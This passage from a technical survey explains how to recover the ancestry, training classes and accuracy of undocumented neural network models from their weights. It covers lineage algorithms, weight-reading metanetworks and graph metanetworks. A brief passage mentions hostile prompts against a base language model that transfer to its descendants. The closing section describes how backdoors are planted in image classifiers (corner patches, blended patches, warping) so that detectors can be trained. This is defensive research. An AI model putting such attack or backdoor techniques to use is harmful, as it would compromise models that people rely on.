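where E means the average over the layer. The six weights −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 have a kurtosis of 3. In the models they tracked, kurtosis rose almost steadily during broad pre-training and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning for a narrow task. They suggest that broad data calls for more varied weights, but this is an intuition and they did not test it.

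The MoTHer algorithm scores each possible arrow from parent to child by the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if their kurtosis suggests the opposite direction. It then finds the tree that connects all the models with the lowest total score. The user must specify whether each model came from broad or narrow training, because kurtosis is expected to change in opposite directions in the two cases.

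For LoRA models with the adapter already added to the base, MoTHer measures the distance between two models by the rank of the difference between their weight matrices. A child made with an adapter of rank r differs from its parent by a matrix of rank at most r, while two children with adapters of ranks r₁ and r₂ can differ by a matrix of rank up to r₁ + r₂. The rank therefore tends to be lower between a parent and child than between siblings. On a set of 105 models with adapters of varying rank, MoTHer got every arrow right with this measure and 78% right with the ordinary distance.

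On the authors' own models, MoTHer also reached 96% accuracy for adapters of equal rank and 94% for full fine-tuning. When a tree mixed both kinds, accuracy was 90% within each tree. On five versions of Stable Diffusion with documented ancestry, MoTHer misplaced one, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

MoTHer did much worse on ordinary public models. For the atlas, Horwitz and colleagues tested it on three families from Hugging Face and compared it with a new set of rules. Their simple baseline attached every model to the parent with the most children.

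| Family | Most common parent | MoTHer | Atlas rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (language) | 15.0% | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 25.0% | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (images) | 36.8% | 50.5% | 85.1% |

The atlas rules use upload dates instead of kurtosis. Among more than 400,000 documented relationships, the parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of cases. Comparing dates therefore rules out most links that reverse parent and child, but an earlier date does not show that a model is a parent.

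Dates also help distinguish two patterns that are hard to tell apart by distance alone. Some uploaders publish a series of checkpoints from one training run, each descended from the last. Others train many models from the same parent with slightly different settings, and these siblings can be closer to one another than to the parent. The program checks a model's five nearest neighbours. If the models closer in weights also tend to be closer in time, it treats them as a series and picks the nearest earlier model as the parent. Otherwise, it picks the oldest of the nearby earlier models.

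These accuracies are somewhat higher than they would be for a model with an empty card, because the program used the declared parents of merged models when it had them. Without the special treatment of merges, accuracy dropped by 0.3 to 3.8 points. Not every rule helped every family. Removing the rule for duplicates raised accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2 to 88.8%.

### Provenance tests for language models

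Newer tests for language models compare outputs instead of weights, so they can include models available only through a paid service. They require running the models, but unlike weight distance, they aren't affected if an uploader reorders a model's neurons before publishing it. Reordering may move the weights far from the root's without changing the outputs.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, describe an earlier method for testing whether two models are related, Model Provenance Testing, which Nikolic and colleagues published in 2025. It measures how often a model and a candidate ancestor predict the same next token (a word or piece of a word), then checks whether they agree more often than the candidate does with models known to be unrelated. The test can support a claim that two models are related, but it can't show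 which descends from the other, because the agreement rate is the same in both directions.

Other methods draw family trees from output similarity. *PhyloLM* (2024) reports that its tree matched the true one in a test with five models, although the root was in the wrong place when the comparison used code. The method puts every model at the tip of a branch, even ancestors of other models in the set, such as Mistral 7B. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds a tree from summaries of how models behave and reports that it generally follows the real order of development, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. But Meta trained Llama 3 from scratch, so this step is not descent in the sense of a Model Tree. Similar data and methods can produce similar behaviour, so a user who needs a set of comparable weights can't rely on behavioural similarity.

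Ogawa and colleagues recover direction by using the traces of each round of fine-tuning. Let S_m(x, y) be the average log-probability per token that model m gives to the answer y after the prompt x. For a set of examples P_τ from task τ, they define the change from model f to model m as

δ_τ(f → m) = average over P_τ of [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)]

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a root model on arithmetic to make model A, then fine-tunes A on translation to make model B. B should be better than the root at both tasks, but better than A only at translation, because it inherited A's arithmetic ability. The change in translation performance from B to A is negative. This pattern suggests that A is B's parent. The program scores every possible parent-child link this way and finds the tree with the highest total score.

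The test covered 25 small trees built from three base models and seven tasks. Given the actual fine-tuning examples, the program found the correct parent for 74% of models, compared with about 17% by guessing in a seven-model tree. The program also assumes that the user knows the root and all the tasks, and that no intermediate model is missing. An auditor checking a contractor's work may have that information, but someone trying to identify a model with an empty model card usually won't.

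### Quantized and merged models

Quantizing a model, for example from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, produces a near-copy of it. The copy and the original are almost equally far from every other model, so a program can easily mistake the copy for the parent of a model that was fine-tuned from the original. In the atlas data, 99.41% of quantized models had no descendants, presumably because people prefer to fine-tune the more accurate original. Horwitz and colleagues therefore never allow a quantized model to be a parent. Without that rule, their accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80.4% to 36.6%.

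Quantized files are usually easy to recognise from their number format or how few distinct values they contain. Measuring distances requires first converting the stored integers back to ordinary weights with the scale factors in the file. Some 4-bit formats pack two weights into each byte, so the stored shapes no longer match the architecture.

Most of a model's description also applies to a quantized version of it, although the quantized version's performance needs a separate test. If a model's distance to a documented model is zero and their architectures and settings match, it is an exact copy, and everything in the documented model's card about how that model works applies to it.

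Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. A merged model has several parents, so no Model Tree can represent it correctly. Distance can also fail to identify the parents. Suppose two siblings differ from their root by perpendicular changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, each of length d. Their average differs from the root by (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2 and from the siblings by ±(Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2. All three distances are d/√2, or about 0.71d, so the root and both parents are equally close to the merged model.

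A merged model is still near its root, so a user can often assign it to the right tree. Popular merging programs write the parents' names into the model card, but that doesn't help if the uploader has deleted the card. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen report only a preliminary experiment on finding both parents from weights. A description of an undocumented language model should therefore call the closest match a probable relative unless there is other evidence that it is the parent.

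### What ancestry adds to a description

If the fifty-output classifier descends from Google's supervised ViT-Base, its description can list the ImageNet pictures Google used to train the ancestor and cite the ancestor's model card. The pictures used in later fine-tuning remain unknown. The ancestor's licence also belongs in the description, because its conditions may apply to descendants.

The ancestor's known weaknesses suggest what to test in the model. Ogawa and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which hostile prompts designed against a pre-trained language model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models. They also cite a method for detecting backdoors (hidden, triggered behaviour) that relies on the base model's weights and is less accurate without them. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove an inherited fault, so a description should present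 it as a risk until someone tests the model.

Horwitz and colleagues also estimated missing task tags by majority vote among a model's relatives, as they did for missing licences. The vote was right for 79% of models, compared with 60% when they used the most common tag overall.

They used the same idea to estimate benchmark scores in the family of Mistral-7B, a language model with many public descendants. Only 300 of the family's roughly 17,500 models had a score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer by repeating common misconceptions. They estimated a model's score by averaging those of its nearest scored relatives, measuring distance in steps along the family graph's arrows in either direction. With five relatives, the average error was 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the graph, and the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.885.

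The mean squared error was 23.5, or a root mean squared error of 4.8 points, so some estimates missed by much more than the average. The method could be tested only on models with scores, which may be better known or more carefully trained than the other 17,200. An estimate based on a model's relatives also cannot reflect anything unusual about the model itself, such as a fine-tuning run that went wrong.

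This matters even more for a classifier's classes, since people usually fine-tune the same root to get different classes. A close relative of the fifty-output model might recognise birds, tumours or road signs. To find out which classes the model itself learned, the user has to look at how its weights differ from those of its relatives.

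## Predicting training classes for models with a common ancestor

Researchers use the classifier half of Model Jungle to measure how well a metanetwork can identify a model's training classes. It contains 4,000 models in four trees of 1,000. The roots are ResNet-101 and three versions of ViT-Base: Google's supervised version, trained on labelled images, and DINO and MAE, trained on unlabelled ones. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 50 classes chosen at random from the 100 in CIFAR100. The metanetwork must predict those 50 classes from one of the model's weight matrices.

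About 700 models in each tree are used to train the metanetwork, 100 to choose settings and 200 to test it. There are about 10²⁹ ways to pick 50 classes out of 100, so a test model's combination is almost certainly new, and the metanetwork has to detect each class separately. It gives 100 yes-or-no answers per model. Accuracy is the share of correct answers across all test models, and guessing scores 50%.

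An accuracy of 88.5% means 11.5 wrong answers in 100. If these are split evenly between missing classes and wrongly included ones, about 44 of the 50 classes on the list are right, compared with 25 by guessing. Because the model has 50 outputs, a user can ensure an even split by listing the 50 classes with the highest scores. Each wrong class on the list then takes the place of a right one.

The prediction is an unordered set of classes. For the fifty-output classifier, it might include "tractor" without showing whether it belongs to position 31. The user would still have to run pictures through the model to match names to positions, but a short list of candidates makes this much easier.

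### How a class affects a hidden layer

Suppose a layer with weights W turns an input h into an output z = Wh. If L is the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce), its gradient with respect to the weights is

∇_W L = (∇_z L) hᵀ

Each training picture therefore changes the layer's weights according to the layer's input for that picture and the correction its output needs. At the start of fine-tuning, a given picture of a tiger produces the same input h in every model with the same root, so tiger pictures should change the weights of all these models in similar directions.

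Shin and colleagues show that after one step of plain gradient descent, the difference between two models in a tree depends only on the difference between their training tasks. The relationship becomes less exact as the models move apart, and the analysis doesn't cover the more elaborate update rules that many trainers use. Each class also has only a faint effect, since it supplies just 2% of a model's training pictures.

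### A linear reader

The simplest metanetwork is the weighted sum from the ResNet9 experiment. It has one coefficient for each combination of weight and class. For a 768 × 768 matrix and 100 classes, that is 58,982,400 coefficients, about two-thirds the number of weights in ViT-Base. For the ResNet tree, it is 105 million.

Some 590,000 coefficients for each class have to be fitted using about 700 training models, so many different settings fit the training models perfectly, including settings that rely on accidental differences between those models. Horwitz and colleagues measured an accuracy of 61.4% on the DINO tree, 66.3% on supervised ViT, 66.6% on MAE and 71.3% on ResNet. At 61.4%, about 31 of 50 listed classes would be right.

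### ProbeX

To reduce the number of coefficients, Horwitz and colleagues designed ProbeX, short for "Probing Experts". Its linear version computes all 100 scores as

y = T Σₗ Mₗ Vᵀ Xᵀ uₗ

The calculation runs from right to left, with these sizes for a 768 × 768 layer:

- uₗ is the l-th of 128 probes, each a list of 768 learned numbers.
- X is the model's weight matrix, and Xᵀuₗ is the layer's response to the probe, another 768 numbers.
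- V is a 768 × 128 matrix that all probes share. It compresses each response to 128 numbers.
- Mₗ is a small encoder, a 128 × 128 matrix of which each probe has its own.
- Σₗ adds up the 128 encoded responses.
- T is the prediction head, a 100 × 128 matrix that turns the sum into the list of scores y, with one score for each class.

The probes and V contain 98,304 numbers each, the encoders contain 2,097,152, and T contains 12,800. The total is 2.3 million, about 4% of what the linear reader needs. Training adjusts all these numbers together, including the probes, to reduce errors on the training models.

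Horwitz and colleagues write Xᵀuₗ in the main text but Xuₗ in the appendix proof. The shapes fit either way for a square layer. The probe is a pattern of inputs to the layer in Xu and a pattern across the layer's outputs in Xᵀu. Later papers use Xu for the basic method.

The proof shows how ProbeX relates to the linear reader. If Cᵢⱼₖ is the linear reader's coefficient for the weight in row i and column j and for class k, linear ProbeX is the same calculation with coefficients of the form

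Cᵢⱼₖ = Σₙₘₗ Tₖₙ Mₙₘₗ Vᵢₘ Uⱼₗ

where the columns of U are the probes. This is a Tucker decomposition, which builds a large three-way array from a small one and three thin matrices, much as a LoRA adapter builds a large matrix from two thin ones. With 768 probes and unrestricted encoders, linear probing could reproduce any linear reader, because each probe could pick out one column of X. With 128 probes and shared compression it can express fewer rules, which leaves it less room to fit accidents in the training models.

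The full version of ProbeX also applies relu to the compressed responses before the encoders:

y = T Σₗ Mₗ relu(Vᵀ Xᵀ uₗ)

The relu lets the effect of one weight on a class's score depend on the other weights, because a compressed response counts only when it is above zero. Without the relu, a given change to one weight would always change the score by the same amount.

Horwitz and colleagues tested relu only on image-generation adapters, where it raised accuracy on familiar classes from 95.3% to 97.3% and helped far more on held-out classes. All the classes in the classifier task are familiar, so relu may matter little there. If so, most of the advantage over the linear reader comes from having fewer coefficients. Adding more layers to the encoders lowered accuracy, probably because of overfitting.

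ProbeX reached 70.5% on DINO, 76.5% on MAE, 84.2% on ResNet and 88.5% on supervised ViT. It averaged 79.9%, compared with 66.4% for the linear reader.

### The blind spot in a set of probes

Heo and colleagues point out that different weight matrices can give identical responses to a set of probes. If U is the matrix of probes and Z is any matrix for which ZU = 0, then

(X + Z)U = XU + ZU = XU

Suppose X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the only probe is (1, 1). The probe adds up each row, so the response is (3, 7). Changing the first row to (2, 1) leaves the response at (3, 7), so no encoder could detect the change.

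With 128 probes and 768 inputs, each neuron's incoming weights can change in at least 640 independent directions without affecting the response. This may do less harm than it seems, because training chooses probes that help tell the training models apart. The argument also doesn't show that these directions contain information about the classes.

Their method, MVProbe (for "multi-view probe"), reads the same matrix in four ways, each with its own probes:

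| View | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Row | XU₁ | How each output neuron combines its inputs |
| Column | XᵀU₂ | How each input affects the outputs |
| Row Gram matrix | XXᵀU₃ | Which output neurons have similar incoming weights |
| Column Gram matrix | XᵀXU₄ | Which inputs have similar effects |

A Gram matrix contains the inner product of every pair of rows or columns. This product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. In the example, the column view with the probe (1, 1) gives (4, 6) before the change and (5, 5) after it. The column Gram view gives (24, 34) before the change and (27, 31) after it. Both views can therefore detect a change that the row view misses.

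The extra views take little compute. Multiplying Xᵀ by the probes, and then X by the result, avoids forming the Gram matrix. For a 768 × 768 layer, this takes about 151 million multiplications instead of 528 million.

The four views produce numbers on different scales. If every weight doubles, the row and column responses double but the Gram responses quadruple. MVProbe therefore standardises each set of responses by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Heo and colleagues found that this step raised accuracy in 89% of layers, by an average of 2.8 points.

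To separate the effect of the views from the effect of more probes, they also gave ProbeX 512 probes, as many as the four views use together. MVProbe was still 2.0 to 5.1 points more accurate. The row view alone, with MVProbe's other settings and only 128 probes, scored higher than the 512-probe ProbeX on three of the four trees. On ResNet it reached 90.4%, against 87.2%. Standardisation or other training settings must therefore explain part of the improvement. Adding the other three views raised accuracy by 1.8 points on ResNet, 4.1 on DINO, and between 1.8 and 4.1 on the other two trees.

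Adding views that can distinguish more matrices in principle does not always improve accuracy. Shin and colleagues prove that products of three or more copies of X and Xᵀ can separate matrices that none of the lower products can. They added three-fold products to MVProbe and compared the result with a version that had the same number of branches but no new products. The new products raised accuracy from 92.4% to 93.7% on ResNet, lowered it from 78.6% to 77.2% on DINO, and made little difference on the other trees.

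### Subtracting a reference before probing

Shin and colleagues keep MVProbe's four views but change what goes into them. Their method, DSProbe (for "displacement probe"), subtracts the root's weight matrix R from the model's matrix X, which leaves the displacement, the part that fine-tuning changed. The inputs to the four views become

X − R,  (X − R)ᵀ,  XXᵀ − RRᵀ,  XᵀX − RᵀR

For the Gram views, the method subtracts one Gram matrix from another instead of computing the Gram matrix of the displacement. With a single weight, this preserves the direction of the change. If the weight goes from 10 to either 10.1 or 9.9, the squared displacement is 0.01 in both cases, but the difference between the squares is 2.01 for the increase and −1.99 for the decrease.

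Shin and colleagues also offer a reason for using Gram matrices at all. For one small step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the column Gram matrix changes by approximately

−η(ghᵀ + hgᵀ)

Here h is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. The change therefore combines the features present in the input with the features that affect performance on the task. Gram displacements thus plausibly contain information about the training classes, although this doesn't prove that they predict those classes better than other views do.

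A refined version, R-DSProbe, learns the reference R instead of using the root. R starts as the average of the tree's training models, and training adjusts it together with the probes. To keep training stable, the program limits each adjustment to 0.1% of the size of the average. Learning R can remove changes that many models in a tree share and that are of little use for predicting their classes.

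### Why subtraction helps

It is not obvious that subtracting a reference should make any difference. The row view shows the problem:

(X − R)U = XU − RU

The same RU is subtracted from every model in the tree, so the subtraction gives the metanetwork no new information about how the models differ from each other.

One likely explanation is that subtracting the root's response makes the information easier to use. Suppose the root's response to a probe is 100 and two fine-tuned models respond with 101 and 99. Relu leaves both numbers unchanged, and they differ by only 2%. After subtraction they are 1 and −1, and relu keeps the 1 and replaces the −1 with zero. A more flexible metanetwork could learn to subtract the 100 itself, but MVProbe has no constant term at that point. Shin and colleagues ran several controls to find out what kind of subtraction is needed.

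The table gives the accuracy of the same four-view metanetwork with different references, in per cent.

| What the metanetwork subtracts | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MVProbe) | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| A random matrix as large as the root | 91.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| The root (DSProbe) | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| The average of the training models | 95.4 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 77.8 |
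| A learned reference (R-DSProbe) | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

Subtracting a random matrix made little difference, so the benefit depends on what the reference contains. Subtracting the average worked about as well as subtracting the root, as expected, because the average is the root plus the average change from fine-tuning, and subtracting it removes both.

DINO is an exception. Neither the root nor the average improved its accuracy, and the learned reference added only 1.2 points. This is partly because subtracting the root on DINO helped the row view but lowered the accuracy of both Gram views when each view was tested alone. The learned reference improved all three views on all four trees.

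Another control replaced the reference with a free offset, a set of constants that the metanetwork adds directly to its responses. The offset can represent every subtraction that R can, and many others, so it should do at least as well if flexibility is what matters. When the constants started at zero, accuracy was 91.1% on ResNet, the same as with no offset, and fell to 78.5% on MAE. When they started at values equivalent to subtracting the average, accuracy rose to 96.7% on ResNet and 83.3% on MAE. A learned reference with the same start and no limit on its adjustments reached 97.3% and 85.0%.

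Shin and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from subtracting a reference in weight space, not from extra capacity. Their results also depend on the starting values. With a good start, even the free offset achieved between 54% and 90% of the learned reference's gain over MVProbe. With a random start, the learned reference did worse than no subtraction on three of the four trees. Training evidently needs to start near a good reference to find one.

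The most useful result for undocumented models is that the root isn't necessary. Starting R at the average of the training models instead of at the root changed accuracy by at most 0.32 points. A tree whose root has disappeared from the repository can therefore still have a metanetwork, if enough of the root's descendants have known classes.

### Results on the four trees

The next table brings together the main results. The accuracies are percentages, and every method reads a single layer.

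| Method | Probes | Source | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reader | None | Horwitz and colleagues | 71.3 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 61.4 |
| ProbeX | 128 | Horwitz and colleagues | 84.2 | 88.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| ProbeX | 128 | Heo and colleagues | 81.6 | 88.1 | 77.1 | 72.5 |
| ProbeX | 512 | Heo and colleagues | 87.2 | 90.3 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| ProbeX | 512 | Shin and colleagues | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
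| MVProbe | 4 × 128 | Heo and colleagues | 92.2 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 78.3 |
| MVProbe | 4 × 128 | Shin and colleagues | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| DSProbe | 4 × 128 | Shin and colleagues | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| R-DSProbe | 4 × 128 | Shin and colleagues | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

The 512-probe ProbeX scored 2.7 points higher on ResNet and 3.4 points lower on DINO when Shin and colleagues ran it than when Heo and colleagues did. The choice of layer explains some of the difference. Shin and colleagues used the validation models to pick the best layer for each method separately. Heo and colleagues used layer 67 for ResNet, where ProbeX scored 81.6%, although their layer-by-layer results show it scoring 83.2% at layer 59. Their comparison therefore somewhat understates ProbeX on ResNet. MVProbe leads the 512-probe ProbeX on ResNet by 5.1 points in Heo and colleagues' results and by 1.2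 points in Shin and colleagues' results.

Rows from the same group are safer to compare. In Shin and colleagues' results, R-DSProbe beats MVProbe by 1.2 points on DINO, about 4 on MAE and supervised ViT, and 6.2 on ResNet. Each figure is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.4 points.

If errors split evenly, R-DSProbe would list about 49 of 50 classes correctly for an average ResNet model and about 40 for an average DINO model. But if each of the 100 answers for a ResNet model had an independent 97.3% chance of being right, only about 7% of ResNet models would get a completely correct list. A description based on these predictions should therefore give a score for each class as well as a list.

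### Choosing a layer

All these methods depend on reading the right layer, and nobody can tell in advance which layer that is. The usual approach is to train a separate metanetwork for every layer and keep the one that does best on the validation models. In Model Jungle, this means trying 74 matrices for a ViT-Base tree and 105 for a ResNet tree.

A poor choice of layer can lower accuracy considerably. Shin and colleagues measured accuracy across the central 70% of each network's layers. For R-DSProbe on supervised ViT, the median was 86.3%, about ten percentage points below the best layer, and the minimum was 67.2%. The choice matters somewhat less with better methods. Averaged over the four trees, the median was 79.8% for R-DSProbe and 71.7% for MVProbe.

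Model Jungle sorts matrices alphabetically by name, so the published layer numbers don't follow depth. In a ViT-Base model, whose blocks run from 0 to 11, block 10 comes right after block 1. Layer 53, the best for R-DSProbe on supervised ViT, is the attention layer's output matrix in block 6. Each block contributes six matrices, so layers 47 and 65, the best for DINO and MAE, must be the same kind of matrix in blocks 5 and 8. A user with little computing time could reasonably start with the attention-output matrices in the middle blocks.

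When Shin and colleagues put the ViT layers in their true order, accuracy peaked near the middle of the network and declined towards both ends. Heo and colleagues divided the layers into early, middle and late groups by list number and found the highest average accuracy in the late group. Nearly half of their early group comes from blocks 10 and 11, at the end of the network, so their comparison is weak evidence of how accuracy varies with depth.

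### Number of probes and training time

Horwitz and colleagues varied the sizes of ProbeX's components on the supervised ViT tree. The length of the final encoding mattered most, with longer encodings giving much better accuracy. The width of the compressed responses had little effect. The number of probes also had little effect up to 256, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that.

The newer methods are larger than ProbeX. With 128 probes in each of four views, R-DSProbe has 35 million parameters on a ViT-Base layer. The learned reference accounts for 0.6 million of these. Nearly all the rest are in the encoder that combines the responses, which grows in proportion to the number of probes.

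Subtracting a reference makes it possible to use far fewer. Shin and colleagues found how many probes per view R-DSProbe needs to match MVProbe with 128:

| Tree | Probes per view | Training time for MVProbe | Training time for R-DSProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 6 | 0.91 minutes | 0.35 minutes |
| Supervised ViT | 24 | 1.39 minutes | 0.56 minutes |
| MAE | 32 | 1.38 minutes | 0.62 minutes |
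| DINO | 96 | 1.31 minutes | 1.15 minutes |

With 6 probes per view, the ResNet metanetwork has 2.2 million parameters instead of 34.5 million.

These times are for one layer on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation graphics card. At 1.4 minutes per layer, searching all 74 layers of a ViT-Base tree would take less than two hours. Horwitz and colleagues report under ten minutes per layer for ProbeX on a small card with 10 GB of memory, so a full search on that card could take up to about 12 hours. After the search, each undocumented model requires downloading only about 2.4 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

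### Covering more trees

The simplest way to cover several trees is to train a separate metanetwork for each. Four full-size R-DSProbe metanetworks have 139 million parameters in total, and each additional tree adds about 35 million.

To study negative transfer, Shin and colleagues used a much smaller metanetwork, in which all four trees share an encoder and prediction head. With a learned reference for each tree, it has 39 million parameters, about 1.3 million of them specific to each tree. Sharing reduced accuracy most on DINO, from 78.8% to 76.5%. Even so, the shared R-DSProbe averaged 87.6%, a higher average than that of four separate metanetworks that take the raw weights as input.

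The shared encoder was trained on all four trees at once, each with its full set of labelled models. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether somebody could add a fifth tree with only a few labelled examples.

Horwitz and colleagues say a main limitation of ProbeX is that each new tree requires training a new metanetwork. Training takes minutes but requires labelled models. Model Jungle has about 700 per tree for training, and accuracy improves with more training models. To cover a newly popular root, someone would have to find hundreds of reliably documented descendants or fine-tune them for the purpose.

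The labels also limit which classes the metanetwork can detect. CIFAR100 has no peacock class, so a metanetwork trained on Model Jungle's classifiers can't detect that a model recognises peacocks. Horwitz and colleagues tried to get around this by training ProbeX to match classifier weights with a text model's representations of class names. In preliminary experiments, this worked for classes in the training examples but not for held-out classes. To add "peacock", somebody would need to supply models from the same tree trained to recognise peacocks.

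## Comparing models that share no ancestor

The metanetworks in the previous section work only on descendants of a known root. If a model does not belong to a known tree, a method has to compare it with unrelated models, whose neurons do not share a common order.

### Summary statistics

The simplest approach reduces each layer to a few statistics that don't depend on neuron order. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues used the mean, variance and quantiles of each layer's weights to predict a network's accuracy. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the weights falls.

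The method, usually called StatNN, is still a common baseline. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) tested it on ResNet-18 image classifiers that each started from different random weights. They scored it with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. StatNN's τ for test accuracy was 0.837, so it picked the more accurate model in about 92% of pairs.

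Some very different networks have the same statistics, because the statistics leave out the connections between neurons. In the two-neuron network from earlier, f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 5·relu(3x), exchanging only the outgoing weights, 2 and 5, gives 5·relu(x) + 2·relu(3x). Both layers keep the same statistics, but the output for an input of 1 falls from 17 to 11.

This loss matters more for some properties than for others. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the size of a network's weights and its accuracy, which probably explains much of StatNN's success at predicting accuracy. Training classes are harder to predict from the statistics, which did little better than guessing on Model Jungle's ViT-Base trees. Training on tigers instead of tractors changes the direction in which the weights move, but it may hardly affect the average or spread of a layer's weights.

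### Treating a network as a graph

A graph metanetwork keeps the connections that summary statistics discard. It represents each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge between two nodes, and it attaches biases to the nodes as numbers. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a channel and each edge holds a whole filter, such as the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter.

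The metanetwork then updates the graph by message passing, in which every node combines its own value with information from its neighbours. A simplified version of one update in Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' method is

h′(v) = relu(b₀ + b₁h(v) + b₂m_in(v) + b₃m_out(v))

Here h(v) is the node's current value, m_in(v) is the mean of its incoming weights and m_out(v) is the mean of its outgoing weights. The metanetwork learns the coefficients b₀ to b₃ and uses the same ones for every node.

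Suppose every hidden node in the two-neuron network starts at zero, b₀ is −5, and b₂ and b₃ are both 1. The neuron with weights 1 and 2 gets relu(1 + 2 − 5) = 0, and the neuron with weights 3 and 5 gets relu(3 + 5 − 5) = 3. Their sum is 3, and it stays 3 if the file lists the neurons in the opposite order. For the network with exchanged outgoing weights, the values are 1 and 0, so the sum is 1. The sum therefore doesn't depend on neuron order, but it does change when the outgoing weights are exchanged, a change that StatNN missed.

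Reordering the neurons reorders the update's results in the same way (the update is equivariant) and leaves the final sum unchanged (the sum is invariant). In practice, each node and edge holds a list of several dozen numbers, and the edges are updated too. An edge's new value depends on its old value, the two nodes it connects, and the average of the other weights in its row, its column and its whole matrix. Repeating the update spreads information further through the network.

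Some reorderings change what a network computes, so the metanetwork must distinguish them from those that don't. It therefore gives every node a label shared only within its layer, which distinguishes a neuron in layer 2 from one in layer 9. In attention layers, queries and keys must be reordered together, so Kalogeropoulos and colleagues put matching query and key weights on the same edge. They also give each attention head its own group of nodes.

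The graphs are very large. ViT-S/16, a smaller relative of ViT-Base with about 21.7 million weights, becomes a graph of 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges. The hierarchical method updates this graph once, then pools the neurons of each attention head or layer into a single node. Pooling uses quantities such as the mean and maximum, which don't depend on the order of the neurons. The pooled graph has only 88 nodes and 123 edges, so further updates take very little computation.

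### Four new collections of models

Earlier collections of ResNet-18 models varied only the random seed, and researchers had released only a small part of a comparable set of vision transformers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore trained four new collections:

| Collection | Models | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1,600 | Random starting weights, learning rate and weight decay |
| ViT-S/16 | 728 | Five pretrained ancestors and the fine-tuning settings |
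| Vision transformers of many sizes | 1,015 | 68 architectures with 2 to 86 million weights, cut from eight ViT-Base models, and the fine-tuning settings |
| Backdoored ResNet-18 | 600 | Three kinds of backdoor, the target class and the share of altered pictures |

Each model was saved at five stages of training, and all five versions went into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a metanetwork could have scored well by recognising an earlier version of a test model. Both ResNet-18 collections use the ten classes of CIFAR10, and both transformer collections use all 100 classes of CIFAR100. Since every model in a collection learned the same classes, these experiments can't show whether a graph metanetwork could identify an unknown model's classes.

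### Predicting accuracy

The table gives Kendall's τ for predicted accuracy. The flat method updates only the full graph of neurons, while the hierarchical method also works on heads and layers or, for ResNet-18, on layers and blocks.

| Test models | StatNN | Flat graph | Hierarchical graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| ResNet-18, using 10% of the training models | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.860 |
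| ViT-S/16, with ancestors seen in training | 0.877 | 0.804 | 0.929 |
| Transformers of new shapes but familiar sizes | 0.795 | 0.577 | 0.849 |
| Transformers larger than any in training | 0.445 | 0.079 | 0.207 |

On ResNet-18, the hierarchy helps mainly when labelled models are scarce. On ViT-S/16, the flat method does worse than simple statistics, at least partly because only one round of updates fits in the memory of a 64 GB graphics card. A hierarchical metanetwork with no more parameters than the flat one still reached 0.936, so its advantage doesn't come from having more parameters.

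None of the methods worked well on larger transformers. StatNN ranked them most accurately, but its accuracy estimates were much too spread out. The hierarchical method ranked them poorly and underestimated the accuracy of the largest ones, although its estimates were closer overall.

In a control experiment, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues removed the hierarchical method's update on the graph of neurons and pooled the weights directly into layers. On ResNet-18, τ was 0.898 with all the training models and 0.851 with 10% of them, almost the same as with the update. Modelling the connections between individual neurons therefore did little to improve predictions of accuracy. Most of the gain over StatNN came from relating each layer's summary to those of neighbouring layers.

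The most relevant test for a model of unknown ancestry used the ViT-S/16 collection. The metanetworks were trained on descendants of four of its five ancestors, then ranked descendants of the fifth by predicted accuracy. The hierarchical method's Kendall's τ was 0.885 on test models from the first four families but only 0.203 on the fifth, which means that it put about 60% of pairs in the right order. On the fifth family, the flat method scored 0.109 and StatNN 0.003. All three methods' predictions had larger errors there than assigning every model the family's average accuracy.

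Neuron order can't explain this failure, because none of the three methods depends on it. Pretraining must leave other differences between families that can skew a metanetwork's accuracy predictions. The ResNet-18 models had no common ancestor either, but they shared a dataset and most of their training procedure, so each test model closely resembled the training models. A public model with an unknown root may not resemble any model the metanetwork was trained on.

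### Detecting backdoors

To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a pattern to some training pictures and relabels them with a target class. The trained model then tends to choose that class whenever the pattern appears. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 models for each of three attacks. BadNets puts a white patch in the corner of a picture, Blended uses a faint version of the patch, and WaNet slightly warps the whole picture. For every backdoored model, they also trained a clean one with the same seed and settings, so a detector had to rely on the effects of the altered pictures.

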